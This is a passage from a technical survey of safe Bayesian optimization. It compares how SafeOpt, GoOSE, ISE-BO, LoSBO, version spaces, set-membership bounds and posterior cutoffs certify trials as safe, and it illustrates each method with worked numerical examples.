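- f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L and has an RKHS norm of at most B,
- the noise is bounded and has mean zero given everything that happened before,
- the seed set is not empty and all trials in it are safe, and
- β follows the formula of Srinivas and colleagues.

With probability at least 1 − δ, two things then hold together. All trials are safe, and from some round t\* onwards the trial with the highest lower bound is at most ε worse than the best trial in R̄_ε(S₀). The round t\* is the smallest t for which

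t / (βₜ²γₜ) ≥ C (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²,

where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ) and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of trials that would be reachable with ε = 0.

The proof divides the run into stages during which the safe set does not change. Within a stage, the widest interval among the expanders and maximizers keeps shrinking. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next measurement enlarges the safe set and a new stage begins, or the safe set already contains all of R̄_ε(S₀). The same argument for the maximizers shows that the learner has found a nearly optimal trial within the safe set. The bound depends on the number of reachable trials because a stage may add only one trial.

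With 1,000 reachable trials, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, t\* is about 62 million rounds, even if β stays at 6 and γ at 10. The theorem's safety guarantee applies from the first round. Its convergence guarantee shows that SafeOpt does not get stuck, but t\* is too large to help plan an experiment.

### Certifying with a Lipschitz constant or with the band

SafeOpt's rule for extending the safe set differs from the condition ℓ(x) ≥ h because it uses the band only at trials already in the set and relies on L for trials outside it. Sui and colleagues also describe a version that accepts a trial if it passes either test, and they note that in practice one can drop L and use the band alone.

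Both tests require a trial to be safe under every function in a set, but they use different sets. If every function in the set stays within the band and changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for any x, no function in the set can be lower at x′ than ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′). The Lipschitz assumption removes functions from the set, which can allow more trials to be certified as safe.

In the running example, the lower bound at 0 is 0.42. With L = 2, the trial at 0 is enough to classify every point within 0.21 as safe, whereas the band alone reaches only 0.14. This value of L requires no further assumption because the norm bound B = 2 already implies it for this kernel. If L were above about 3, the band alone would reach further.

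If the engineer has to guess L separately, a guess that is too low can make the test that uses L certify unsafe trials, even when the band is correct. Without L, safety depends entirely on the kernel, the norm bound and the noise assumption. Fiedler and colleagues report that the version without L has been particularly popular in robotics, but they argue that an engineer who knows L should use it. Their algorithm, LoSBO, relies on L instead of the norm bound for safety.

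Dropping L weakens the theory. Sui and colleagues can prove a variant of their theorem for the version that accepts either test, but the number of reachable trials in the formula for t\* becomes the number of all trials in D. The reachable set also needs a new definition, since it no longer follows from L. Bottero and colleagues define one step using all GP posteriors whose bands contain the true constraint function and extend at most ε to each side within the current safe set. A new trial is reachable if all of these posteriors certify it. This is again a unanimity condition, but over the data sets that the learner might have collected.

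### Why optimism fails, even inside the safe set

GP-UCB, a natural choice for ordinary optimization, always tries the point with the highest upper bound. This rule is optimistic because one function in the confidence set with a high value at a point is enough to favor that point, whereas safety depends on the function with the lowest value. Far from the data, the band is wide in both directions, so the points with the highest upper bounds often have the lowest lower bounds. In the running example, the upper bound is 1.56 at the seed and peaks at 5.8 near x = 1.9. GP-UCB would therefore make its second trial more than ten times as far out as the safe set allows, at a point where the lower bound is −5.5.

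One repair is to apply the same rule only within the safe set, which Sui and colleagues call Safe-UCB. It has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt, but it can stop exploring too early. Suppose the best trial in the interior of the safe set has a lower bound of 0.9, and a trial at the edge has an upper bound of 0.3. Safe-UCB would not measure the edge trial again, because that trial cannot be the optimum. But a precise measurement there might show that trials beyond it are safe, and one of those might have a value of 2. SafeOpt avoids this problem by treating the edge trial as a potential expander, whatever its reward.

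Max-value entropy search has the same problem as GP-UCB. It chooses the trial that should reveal most about the highest value of f. Bottero and colleagues restricted it to the safe set and found that it did about as well as SafeOpt when the same function was used for reward and safety, because the edge of the safe set was often a promising place to look for the optimum too. It did very poorly when reward and safety were separate, unrelated functions.

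### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and Safe-UCB on simulated functions and two recorded datasets, so none of the algorithms chose trials for live animals, patients or film viewers.

The simulation used 100 random functions drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel on a 50 × 50 grid, and estimated L from the slopes of several sampled functions. The safe algorithms ran on each function from 100 random seed points, for 100 rounds each. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB hardly ever tried a point below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so repeatedly. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value than Safe-UCB on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum, as just described. GP-UCB found better values than either because it could search outside the reachable set.

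The second test used MovieLens-100k, which contains ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Sui and colleagues fitted a model with 20 hidden features to some of the users and modelled each new user's ratings as a GP with a linear kernel. For up to 300 rounds, the algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated, and received the recorded rating as feedback. For one user, all three algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, but the fourth film that GP-UCB picked, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. Across all test users, GP-UCB violated the constraint considerably earlier than the other two algorithms, which very rarely made unsafe recommendations.

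The medical test used recordings of muscle activity from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. The stimulations used 126 electrode configurations, each described by four numbers for the positions of the cathode and anode. The algorithms searched for configurations with a strong muscle response, and a response below the threshold counted as unsafe. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set, with very similar average responses.

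These results show that restricting trials to the safe set prevents most violations when the model is good. They are weaker evidence about a first session with a new patient. The simulated functions came from the same GP that the algorithms assumed, and in the medical test Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to recorded stimulations, which would not exist for a new patient. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the paper's description that the experiments used a heuristic value of β instead of the one in the safety theorem. If so, the theorem did not apply to the algorithm tested.

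### Learning only what the optimizer needs

SafeOpt runs many trials on the edge of the safe set, even where nothing good could lie beyond it. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) separates expansion from optimization. Its algorithm, StageOpt, expands the safe set until the remaining expanders have narrow confidence intervals, then runs GP-UCB inside it. This is simpler, but the learner still explores the whole edge before it begins to optimize.

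*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposes exploring only when an optimizer's suggestion requires it. Its algorithm, GoOSE, can be added to any optimizer, including an unsafe one such as GP-UCB. GoOSE maintains a pessimistic set of trials that the lower bounds certify as safe, and an optimistic set of trials that could still be certified if f were as high as the upper bounds allow. The optimizer suggests a trial from the optimistic set. If the suggestion is also in the pessimistic set, the learner makes the trial. Otherwise GoOSE measures safe trials that could help certify the suggestion, until the suggestion enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the optimizer has to suggest another trial.

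GoOSE ranks the uncertified trials by how useful certifying each one would be for reaching the suggestion, for example by the length of a path between them. It picks the most useful trial that one more measurement might certify, then measures at the most uncertain safe trial that could help certify it. The theorem guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ for any ranking. In the worst case GoOSE still has to explore everything, so its bound on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's.

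In simulations with functions drawn from a GP, GoOSE combined with GP-UCB had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger with two parameters than with one, since much more of the edge of a two-dimensional safe set is irrelevant to the optimum. Turchetta and colleagues also simulated a rover on terrain models from 16 places on Mars, with a constraint on the steepness of each step. There the pessimistic set also excludes places that the rover could not leave safely. GoOSE found a first safe path to the goal with 30% of the measurements needed by an earlier algorithm that explored without regard to the goal. All these experiments used β = 3 and certified trials with the band alone, so they support the exploration strategy rather than the safety theorem.

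### What a richer seed set buys

The SafeOpt theorems concern the trial that the learner recommends at the end. They do not limit the reward lost to mediocre trials along the way, which matters when each trial is, say, a day of treatment. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) proved that, under a safety constraint, regret has bounds that grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The result extends their earlier work on linear functions and is the first of its kind for reward and constraint functions drawn from GPs. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, uses no Lipschitz constant. It makes T′ random trials from the seed set, then applies GP-UCB within the set where ℓ(x) ≥ h.

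Amani and colleagues compare the learner with the best trial anywhere that clears the threshold by at least ε, not just the best one reachable from the seed set. They can do this because they assume much more about the seed set. If the constraint function is linear, a few varied seed trials determine it everywhere, so the learner can certify a trial on the far side of an unsafe region without crossing that region. The number of seed trials needed in this case grows only in proportion to the number of parameters d. For the squared exponential kernel, the number needed is of the order of (d + ln(T/ε))^d, where T is the number of rounds.

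The seeds must also differ enough from each other. For kernels with a finite-dimensional RKHS, the proof needs a first phase of about

T′ = 8λβ² / (vε²)

rounds, where v measures how much the seed trials vary in the directions that matter to the kernel. With λ = 0.01, β = 6 and ε = 0.1, this is 2,880 rounds for v = 0.1 and 288,000 for v = 0.001. In their simulations, Amani and colleagues cut the first phase off after at most 100 rounds. With a large seed set, SGP-UCB then had lower regret than StageOpt and a version of SafeOpt. With a small one it did badly, and with one of medium size StageOpt did well by comparison. A version without the first phase did poorly throughout: its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, because it never expanded the safe set properly.

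The guarantee also differs from SafeOpt's. Amani and colleagues treat the reward and constraint functions as random draws, so their 1 − δ is partly a probability over functions.

### Choosing trials by what they reveal about safety

SafeOpt measures where the interval is widest, but the width describes uncertainty at the trial itself, and to expand the safe set the learner needs information about trials it may not yet make. Bottero and colleagues compute that information directly, as the mutual information between a measurement at a safe trial x and whether any other point z is safe. The exact value has no closed form, so they use a close approximation that has one. The learner then searches all pairs (x, z), with x in the safe set, for the one with the highest value.

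In the running example, the point z = 0.5 is safe with a probability of about 97% under the GP. A second measurement at x = 0 yields 0.0015 units of information about whether z is safe. A measurement at x = 0.14, the edge of the safe set, yields 0.057, nearly 40 times as much. The method therefore measures at the edge without an explicit rule for doing so or a Lipschitz constant to define expanders.

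The full algorithm, ISE-BO, also computes how much each safe trial would reveal about the highest value of the reward, and chooses the trial with the largest value of either quantity. For a finite set of trials, Bottero and colleagues prove that their exploration rule eventually certifies the whole reachable set with probability at least 1 − δ. The safety guarantee still comes from the lower bound, and the information measure affects only the choice among certified trials.

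ISE-BO did about as well as SafeOpt on 50 pairs of functions drawn from a GP, and better in two harder simulations. In the first, the learner had to pass through a region where f was barely above the threshold, and SafeOpt took longer whenever its Lipschitz constant L was too low or too high. This version of SafeOpt used L only to select the expanders, so a wrong value slowed the search without affecting safety. The second simulation had four or six parameters and more noise on one side of the seed than on the other. SafeOpt divided its trials between the two sides because it selected them using only σ, while ISE-BO concentrated on the side where measurements were more informative.

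Searching over pairs doubles the number of variables in the optimization that picks each trial. For the problems with four and six parameters, Bottero and colleagues therefore searched along one randomly chosen line per round.

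## Exact version spaces: every hypothesis that fits the data

Answering only when all remaining candidates agree does not require Gaussian processes or, in its simplest form, any probability. The approach rests on an idea from Mitchell (1977). *Version Spaces* describes how a program can learn general rules from examples. The program keeps every rule that is consistent with the examples so far and removes those that conflict with a new example. Mitchell discussed the method's use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

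For a class H of hypotheses and exact observations y₁, …, yₜ, the version space is

Vₜ = { g in H : g(xₛ) = yₛ for every s ≤ t }.

If the true function f belongs to H, no observation can conflict with it, so f always stays in Vₜ. Therefore, whenever all members of Vₜ have the same value at a new point, that value is correct.

### A small example

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) built a model of learning around this rule in *Knows What It Knows*. In each round, the learner receives an input, possibly from an adversary, and must either give an accurate answer or reply "don't know". After a "don't know", it observes the outcome. One inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and a good learner replies "don't know" only a limited number of times.

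In their example, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out, but doesn't know which patrons these two are.

With three patrons A, B and C there are six hypotheses, one for each choice of instigator and peacemaker. Suppose A and B come without C, and there is a fight. The peacemaker was evidently absent, so it must be C, and two hypotheses remain:

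| Guests | If A is the instigator | If B is the instigator | Owner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | fight | peace | don't know |
| B alone | peace | fight | don't know |
| A and B | fight | fight | fight |
| any group with C, or nobody | peace | peace | peace |

After one evening, the owner can predict six of the eight possible guest lists. Each "don't know" means that at least two hypotheses disagree, so the outcome removes at least one of them. The owner therefore says "don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. With ten patrons, that limit is 89, whereas an owner who only memorized outcomes might have to see all 1,024 guest lists.

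The example also shows why safe exploration needs more than yes-or-no outcomes. Li and colleagues' learner gets its information from inputs on which the hypotheses disagree, and a safe learner must avoid those inputs. An owner who must never have a fight could only invite groups for which every hypothesis predicts peace. The evening would be peaceful, as every hypothesis predicted, so it would rule none of them out. Numerical measurements avoid this problem. All functions in a set can agree that a trial is above the safety threshold but disagree about how far above, so measuring there can rule some of them out.

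### What certainty costs

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the same rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. Their consistent selective strategy learns from random examples and then classifies a new case only if the whole version space agrees on it. It never makes an error, and they prove that no other rule with this property answers more often. If a rule also answered where two members of the version space disagree, it could be wrong, because the data fit both members and either could be the truth. A single member that disagrees with the rest therefore prevents an answer, however small its posterior probability.

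For a finite class, the strategy answers at least a fraction

1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of new cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. In a bar with ten patrons there are 90 hypotheses, so after 1,000 random evenings the owner can predict at least 93% of further evenings, with δ = 0.01. Here δ is the chance of an uninformative sample, which would leave the owner with fewer answers. It would not make any of them wrong.

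Larger hypothesis classes can make the rule useless. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the example of searching for a single positive case among 2ⁿ inputs, where a learner that has to be sure may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples, or over a million when n = 20. With infinitely many hypotheses, the strategy may never answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the data on two arcs that bulge towards each other and use a straight line to separate the two classes. However many points the learner has seen, for any new point there is a line that classifies all the seen points correctly but separates the new one from the others on its arc. The hypotheses in the version space therefore disagree about practically every new point.

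### Contradiction and improbability

A version space excludes hypotheses that could not have produced the data. A confidence set also excludes hypotheses that could have produced the data only with very unusual noise. Because these can include the true function, a confidence set needs a failure probability δ.

A version space has no failure probability δ to divide among points and rounds. The learner can check its set after every observation, choose each trial based on all earlier ones, and stop at any time. The true hypothesis stays in the set throughout because exact observations cannot contradict it. Most of the analysis used to set the scaling factor β is therefore unnecessary here.

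Both methods need the true hypothesis to be in the class. If it isn't, the version space may eventually become empty, which proves that the class was wrong, but the learner can make a confident mistake first. Suppose that A and B both start fights and C is the peacemaker, which none of the six hypotheses allows. A fight breaks out when A and B come together, and another when A comes alone. The only hypothesis left has A as the instigator, so the owner confidently but wrongly predicts a peaceful evening with B alone. In 2008, Li and colleagues listed learning when the truth is outside the class as an open problem.

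### What noise does to a version space

If the noise is normally distributed, an error of any size is possible, so any function could have produced any reading. The data therefore never rule out a hypothesis, the version space remains the whole class, and the learner can certify no more after a thousand trials than it could before the first.

Treating the readings as exact is worse. In the running example, the learner measured 1 at x = 0, but f(0) may be 0.93. If so, a version space that requires g(0) = 1 excludes f after the first measurement. *Concept Learning*, a set of university course notes, makes the same point about classifiers, where the first incorrect example eliminates the target concept. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, every function that passes through 1 at x = 0 is non-negative at x = 0.5, so the learner would consider that trial safe. But if f starts at 0.93 and falls as fast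 as the constant allows, f(0.5) is −0.07. If the learner measured again at 0 before moving on, it would probably get a different value, which would empty the version space and expose the error.

To handle noise, Li and colleagues let their learner discard hypotheses that the data don't strictly contradict. The learner needs 265 tosses to estimate a coin's probability of landing heads to within 0.1, with δ = 0.01, whereas one observation would be enough if it could observe the probability itself. To choose between two predictors, it sums each one's squared errors over the cases where they clearly disagree, and discards the one with the larger total once there are enough cases. This takes about 4,600 disagreements for the same accuracy and δ. Because the discarded predictor is only improbable and could still be correct, δ now includes the risk of wrong answers.

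### Keeping hypotheses that nearly fit

A version space that tolerates some errors lies between the two kinds of set. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, consider the agnostic setting, where no classifier in the class is always right because the labels are noisy or the class is too narrow. Their strategy keeps every classifier whose error rate on the sample is close to the lowest, and answers only when all of them agree.

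With high probability, every classifier's error rate on the sample is within some s of its true error rate. Let f\* be the classifier with the lowest true error rate and f̂ the one with the lowest error rate on the sample. When the bound holds, the sample error of f\* is at most its true error plus s. Because f\* has the lowest true error, this is at most the true error of f̂ plus s, which is at most the sample error of f̂ plus 2s. So if the set includes every classifier whose sample error is within 2s of the lowest, it contains f\* with high probability.

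As in a version space, the learner keeps hypotheses according to how well they fit the data and answers only when all of them agree. As in a confidence set, a hypothesis may remain despite some conflicts with the data, and δ bounds the probability of removing f\*, the best classifier in the class. The guarantee is that the learner's answers agree with f\*, which may differ from the truth. This is not enough for safe exploration, because if f\* labels some harmful trials as safe, the learner may do so too.

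The tolerance can also be very large. For straight lines in a plane, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the formula keeps every line whose error rate is within 32 percentage points of the lowest. Exact computation is also difficult, and Wiener and El-Yaniv used an approximation in their experiments.

### Bounded noise and bounded slopes

Contradiction becomes possible again when the noise has a known limit. Engineers have long used this in set-membership identification, which describes a system by the set of all models that the data and the assumptions permit. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, apply it to a water heater and a car suspension, among other systems. They assume a bound on the slope of the unknown function and a bound E on the size of the noise. With the Lipschitz constant L as the slope bound, their set is

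V = { g : g has Lipschitz constant L, and |g(xₛ) − yₛ| ≤ E for every s ≤ t }.

This is a version space in which fitting an observation means coming within E of it. Every member g has a value of at least yₛ − E at xₛ, so the Lipschitz inequality gives

g(x) ≥ g(xₛ) − L·d(x, xₛ) ≥ yₛ − E − L·d(x, xₛ).

This holds for every measurement, so the learner can use the one that gives the highest value:

ℓ(x) = maxₛ [ yₛ − E − L·d(x, xₛ) ].

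Each measurement places a cone under the function, with its tip at yₛ − E, and ℓ is the upper surface of these cones. Milanese and Novara prove that ℓ is the highest valid lower bound. It has Lipschitz constant L and, if V is not empty, lies within E of every measurement, so it belongs to V. (Milanese and Novara require differentiable functions, which can come arbitrarily close to ℓ.) The condition ℓ(x) ≥ h is therefore again a unanimity rule, this time over V.

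### LoSBO: the model explores, the cones certify

Fiedler and colleagues put this bound into SafeOpt and called the result LoSBO, for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. After each measurement, the safe set grows by the rule

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ { x : yₜ₋₁ − E − L·d(x, xₜ₋₁) ≥ h }.

The rest of SafeOpt stays as it was, including the GP and the search for potential expanders and maximizers.

The safety theorem assumes that f has Lipschitz constant L, that the noise never exceeds E in absolute value and that all seed trials are safe. Every trial that LoSBO makes is then safe, for any choice of β. To prove it, take any x in the safe set. Either x is a seed, which is safe by assumption, or some earlier measurement yₛ = f(xₛ) + εₛ brought it in. In the second case,

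f(x) ≥ f(xₛ) − L·d(x, xₛ) = yₛ − εₛ − L·d(x, xₛ) ≥ yₛ − E − L·d(x, xₛ) ≥ h.

The first inequality uses the Lipschitz constant, the second the noise bound, and the last the rule for extending the safe set. The argument doesn't involve probability, the kernel, the norm bound or β. The GP is only used to choose among trials that the cones have already certified, so a bad model makes the search slower but not less safe. An engineer can therefore adjust β or refit the kernel during a run without affecting safety, whereas the same changes would invalidate SafeOpt's guarantee.

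Only the condition εₛ ≤ E matters for the proof, because only readings that are too high are dangerous. Fiedler and colleagues note that the upper and lower noise bounds may differ, and may vary with the trial and over time. The limit on how far f can fall need not be proportional to distance either.

Because LoSBO separates safety from the model, SafeOpt's convergence proof, which relies on the GP intervals to extend the safe set, does not carry over to it. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, but they found none in their simulations, where LoSBO ended with slightly better settings on average than SafeOpt with a valid β.

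False alarms are also a practical problem. Suppose the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, and f is barely above the threshold h at the edge of the safe set. About half of the readings there fall below h, and each might trigger an emergency stop although nothing unsafe has happened. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the true noise bound. Then f exceeds h by at least the noise bound at every newly certified trial, so no reading there falls below h.

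LoSBO still needs a grid of possible trials to find expanders, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid. Its safe set is a union of balls, one around each measured point xₛ with radius (yₛ − E − h)/L, and the algorithm searches each ball for the point with the highest upper bound. It has the same safety guarantee as LoSBO.

### Why the cones reach further here, and when they do not

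In the running example, y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0. The cone reaches the threshold at (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45, so LoSBO may try anything up to that distance from the seed. The band with β = 5.7 reached 0.14 by itself and 0.21 combined with L = 2. If the learner measures 1 again at the edge, LoSBO's safe set extends to 0.90 and the band's to about 0.28.

The confidence set is more conservative because of how it treats noise, not because of the norm bound. The functions with an RKHS norm of at most 2 that come within 0.1 of the measurement at 0 form another version space, and all of them are non-negative up to x = 0.48, slightly further than LoSBO's limit. The confidence set also allows for normal noise, which is unbounded, and its noise allowance is 3.7 standard deviations at every point. If noise has a hard limit, it lowers the bound by only 0.1 everywhere.

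The order can reverse when the noise limit is far above the typical error, because a confidence set averages its measurements and LoSBO does not. Suppose a sensor's errors are roughly normal with standard deviation 0.2 but can be as large as 0.8. The true value at 0 is 1, the model uses λ = 0.04, and everything else stays the same. After a single reading of 1, LoSBO certifies trials up to 0.10, while the confidence set certifies nothing beyond the seed, even using L. Ten readings averaging 1 raise the lower end of the band at 0 to about 0.63, so with L = 2 the confidence set certifies trials up to 0.31. LoSBO uses only the highest of the ten readings, typically about 1.3, and so certifies trials up to 0.25. After 100 readings, the confidence set reaches about 0.44 and LoSBO about 0.35.

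When the noise often comes close to its limit, the highest reading minus E quickly approaches the true value, and LoSBO stays ahead. A high L also favours the confidence set. In the original example, the band alone reaches further than LoSBO if the smallest L the engineer can guarantee is above about 6.4. Someone who trusts both sets of assumptions can use the higher of the two lower bounds at each point, and the result is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

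### Is L any easier to know than B?

LoSBO requires a Lipschitz constant L instead of a norm bound, but an engineer who doesn't know the norm bound may not know L either. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* argues that L has a plain physical meaning. Engineers can derive it from knowledge of the machine or from a detailed simulation, but they have to judge case by case whether to rely on it.

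This defence is partly convincing. The norm bound in the running example already implies L = 2, so anyone who can justify B there can also justify L. However, the noise assumption is stricter than before, and a sensor that occasionally produces a wild reading may have no useful E.

Measurements can show that a value of L is too small, but not that it is large enough. Two readings imply a slope of at least (|yₛ − yᵣ| − 2E)/d(xₛ, xᵣ). If the learner in the running example measured 0.2 at x = 0.2, the slope would have to be at least (0.8 − 0.2)/0.2 = 3, and L = 2 would be wrong. Milanese and Novara stress that assumptions that fit all present data may still fail on future data. They suggest fitting a rough model, such as a neural network, and using its steepest slope as the bound. This is reasonable for a water heater with 3,000 recorded samples, but a safe learner has data only from the safe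 region, and the steepest drop may well be at the edge of that region. A controller's performance is commonly measured by its total cost over an unlimited time. This cost grows without bound as the settings approach instability, so no finite L holds over the whole range unless the engineer caps or transforms the cost.

A single L must also cover the steepest part of the function, which makes the learner too cautious everywhere else. Milanese and Novara describe two remedies. The first is to rescale the inputs, so that parameters with strong and weak effects don't have to share a slope bound. The second is to subtract a preliminary model and bound only the slope of the remainder. If a simulator predicts a flat function in the running example, and its error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the same measurement certifies trials up to 1.8 instead of 0.45. The engineer then has to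 know how quickly the simulator's error can change, which may be easier to judge than the slope of f if the simulator is well tested.

A guarantee without δ can still fail if the bound is wrong. If L is set to 2 but the true slope can reach 3, f could be as low as −0.45 at the edge of the first safe set, and LoSBO might choose that point as its second trial.

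## Posterior mass cutoffs: enough probability that the trial is safe

LoSBO certifies trials without using probability. A posterior mass cutoff relies on it entirely. The rule treats f as a random draw from the GP prior, so the posterior assigns a probability to the statement that a given trial is safe. The learner may make the trial if that probability is high enough:

P( f(x) ≥ h | data ) ≥ 1 − δ.

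A posterior mass cutoff allows a trial at x if the functions that fall below h there have a total posterior probability of at most δ. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* uses the probability that the trial is safe as a weight instead of applying a cutoff to it.

Under the posterior, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability that the trial is safe is therefore Φ((μ(x) − h)/σ(x)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. This probability reaches 1 − δ exactly when

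μ(x) − zσ(x) ≥ h, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

This is the safe-set condition of the earlier sections, with the constant z in place of β. Every value of β thus corresponds to some cutoff. In the running example, after one measurement, the limits are:

| Cutoff | z | Furthest trial allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.55 |
| 97.7% | 2.00 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.40 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 0.24 |
| all but 6 in a billion | 5.7 | 0.14 |

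The common choice β = 2 is equivalent to a 97.7% cutoff. The last row is the band with proven coverage for B = 2 and δ = 0.01. It looks far too strict as a cutoff, but its 99% refers to the band's coverage, not to the posterior probability that a trial is safe.

### What the 99% refers to

With a valid β, the 99% is the band's coverage, a probability over the noise alone that holds for any f within the norm bound. A cutoff's 99% is instead the probability that one trial is safe given one data set, averaged over all functions in the prior's support.

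Suppose the performance functions of a factory's machines are independent draws from the prior. An engineer tries x = 0.40 on every machine whose first measurement at 0 was 1. About 1% of these trials are unsafe, in line with the cutoff.

The figure can be very different for a particular machine. A function with an RKHS norm of about 2.5 can have the value 0.9 at x = 0 and −0.05 at x = 0.39. If the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, the learner measures 1 at x = 0 in half the runs on a machine with this function. In those runs, the 99% cutoff allows the unsafe trial at x = 0.39. A confidence set with B = 2.6 covers this function, but it certifies trials only up to x = 0.12.

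One advantage of the cutoff is that, if the prior and the noise model are right, it doesn't matter how the learner chose its trials, because the choice depended only on data that the posterior already takes into account. In the clinic with 100 treatments, a learner with separate 95% intervals went wrong by picking the treatment with the luckiest reading. A prior that reflects how treatments vary pulls the estimate for that treatment towards the others by the right amount.

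But the risk still adds up over a run. With 100 independent risks of 1%, the chance of at least one unsafe trial is 63%, as in the earlier example. If the learner repeats the same trial 100 times, the chance stays at 1%, because either all the trials are safe or none are. For a learner that moves outwards in small steps, the chance is between these two values. To guarantee a 99% chance that all 100 trials are safe without working out how the risks depend on each other, the engineer can limit the risk of each trial to 0.01%. This raises z to 3.72 and shortens the first step from 0.40 to 0.24.

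### Two small probabilities

Suppose that, in a finite list of hypotheses, one predicts that a trial will wreck the machine and all the others predict that it is safe. The first hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.5%. The 99% cutoff allows the trial, but a version space blocks it because no observation has contradicted the first hypothesis. If the prior is right, one in 200 such trials wrecks the machine. That risk may be acceptable for a cheap machine but not for a patient, yet the cutoff is the same for both unless the engineer changes δ.

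The second case has a thousand hypotheses with a prior probability of 0.001 each. The data favour the true one, and its posterior probability rises to 0.002. A learner that discards every hypothesis below 1% discards the true one even as the evidence for it grows, and would have discarded all thousand before the first trial. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1% helps only until someone divides the hypotheses more finely. A cutoff on the probability that the trial is safe also fails. If the true hypothesis predicts disaster and the others do not, the trial has a 99.8% probability of being safe, so the learner goes ahead with it.

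The size of a posterior probability therefore doesn't show whether the data are evidence against a hypothesis. A hypothesis at 0.5% may have fallen from a prior of 90%, while the data may support one at 0.2%.

### Comparing each hypothesis with its own prior

A small change in the rule fixes this. The learner keeps every hypothesis whose posterior probability is at least δ times its prior probability, and makes only trials that are safe under all the remaining hypotheses. With δ = 0.01, the learner keeps the true hypothesis in the second case, where the ratio of posterior to prior is 2. In the first case, if the hypothesis that predicts disaster started at 20%, its ratio is 0.5/20 = 0.025, so the learner keeps it and does not make the trial. If it started at 90%, the ratio is below 0.006 and the learner drops it.

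Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show that the hypotheses with a ratio above δ form a valid confidence set. Let θ\* be the true hypothesis, and let p_θ(data) be the probability of the data under a hypothesis θ. Bayes' rule gives

prior(θ\*) / posterior(θ\*) = Σ_θ prior(θ) · p_θ(data) / p_θ\*(data).

The right-hand side is an average of likelihood ratios. When the next observation y arrives, each likelihood ratio gets multiplied by p_θ(y)/p_θ\*(y). Since θ\* generates the data, the expected value of this factor is

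Σ_y p_θ\*(y) · p_θ(y)/p_θ\*(y) = Σ_y p_θ(y) = 1.

The whole average therefore starts at 1 and stays constant in expectation. By Ville's inequality, which also gave the bound for β, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the truth stays above δ times its prior probability in every round.

This probability is over the data alone, for a fixed θ\*. The set remains valid even if the prior is badly wrong, provided that the prior gives the truth positive probability and the engineer chose it without looking at the data. A bad prior makes the set larger. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate the method with an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls. After drawing 61 balls without replacement, they could conclude with 95% confidence that green was in the majority. A prior concentrated near the true numbers gave the narrowest sets,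 and one concentrated far away gave wider ones. They recommend a uniform prior to users who have no idea what to expect.

The derivation of β used the same technique. When R² = λ, the gambler's average fortune in that proof is exactly the prior-to-posterior ratio at f for a GP centred on f. Computing this ratio requires knowing f, so the proof uses it only to bound the noise and relies on the norm bound B to handle the bias.

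The ratio set shares a limitation with version spaces. A hypothesis that agrees with the truth about every trial made so far has the same ratio as the truth, however strange its predictions about other trials. If such a hypothesis predicts disaster at x, and no safe trial can distinguish it from the truth, the learner can never try x.

### The ratio set for a Gaussian process

This limitation is severe for a GP. In *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020) apply the ratio to functions, using the GP as a working prior that need not be correct. A function's likelihood, and hence its ratio, depends only on its values at the tried points, so the set cannot exclude functions that fall below the threshold right next to a tried point. Neiswanger and Ramdas therefore have to restrict the functions they consider, for example with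 a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant.

In the running example, the ratio set with δ = 0.01 contains the functions with f(0) between 0.62 and 1.38. With the Lipschitz constant L = 2, this certifies trials up to 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the band with β = 5.7 and the same L. Without L, it certifies nothing beyond the seed. A much worse prior, centred on −3 instead of 0 and so wrong by several standard deviations, widens the interval to 0.46 to 1.54 and shortens the learner's first step by about a quarter, to 0.23, but the coverage still holds. Neiswanger and Ramdas assume normal noise, but the argument also works for noise of at most 0.1 with mean zero, because the expected likelihood ratio can then only fall.

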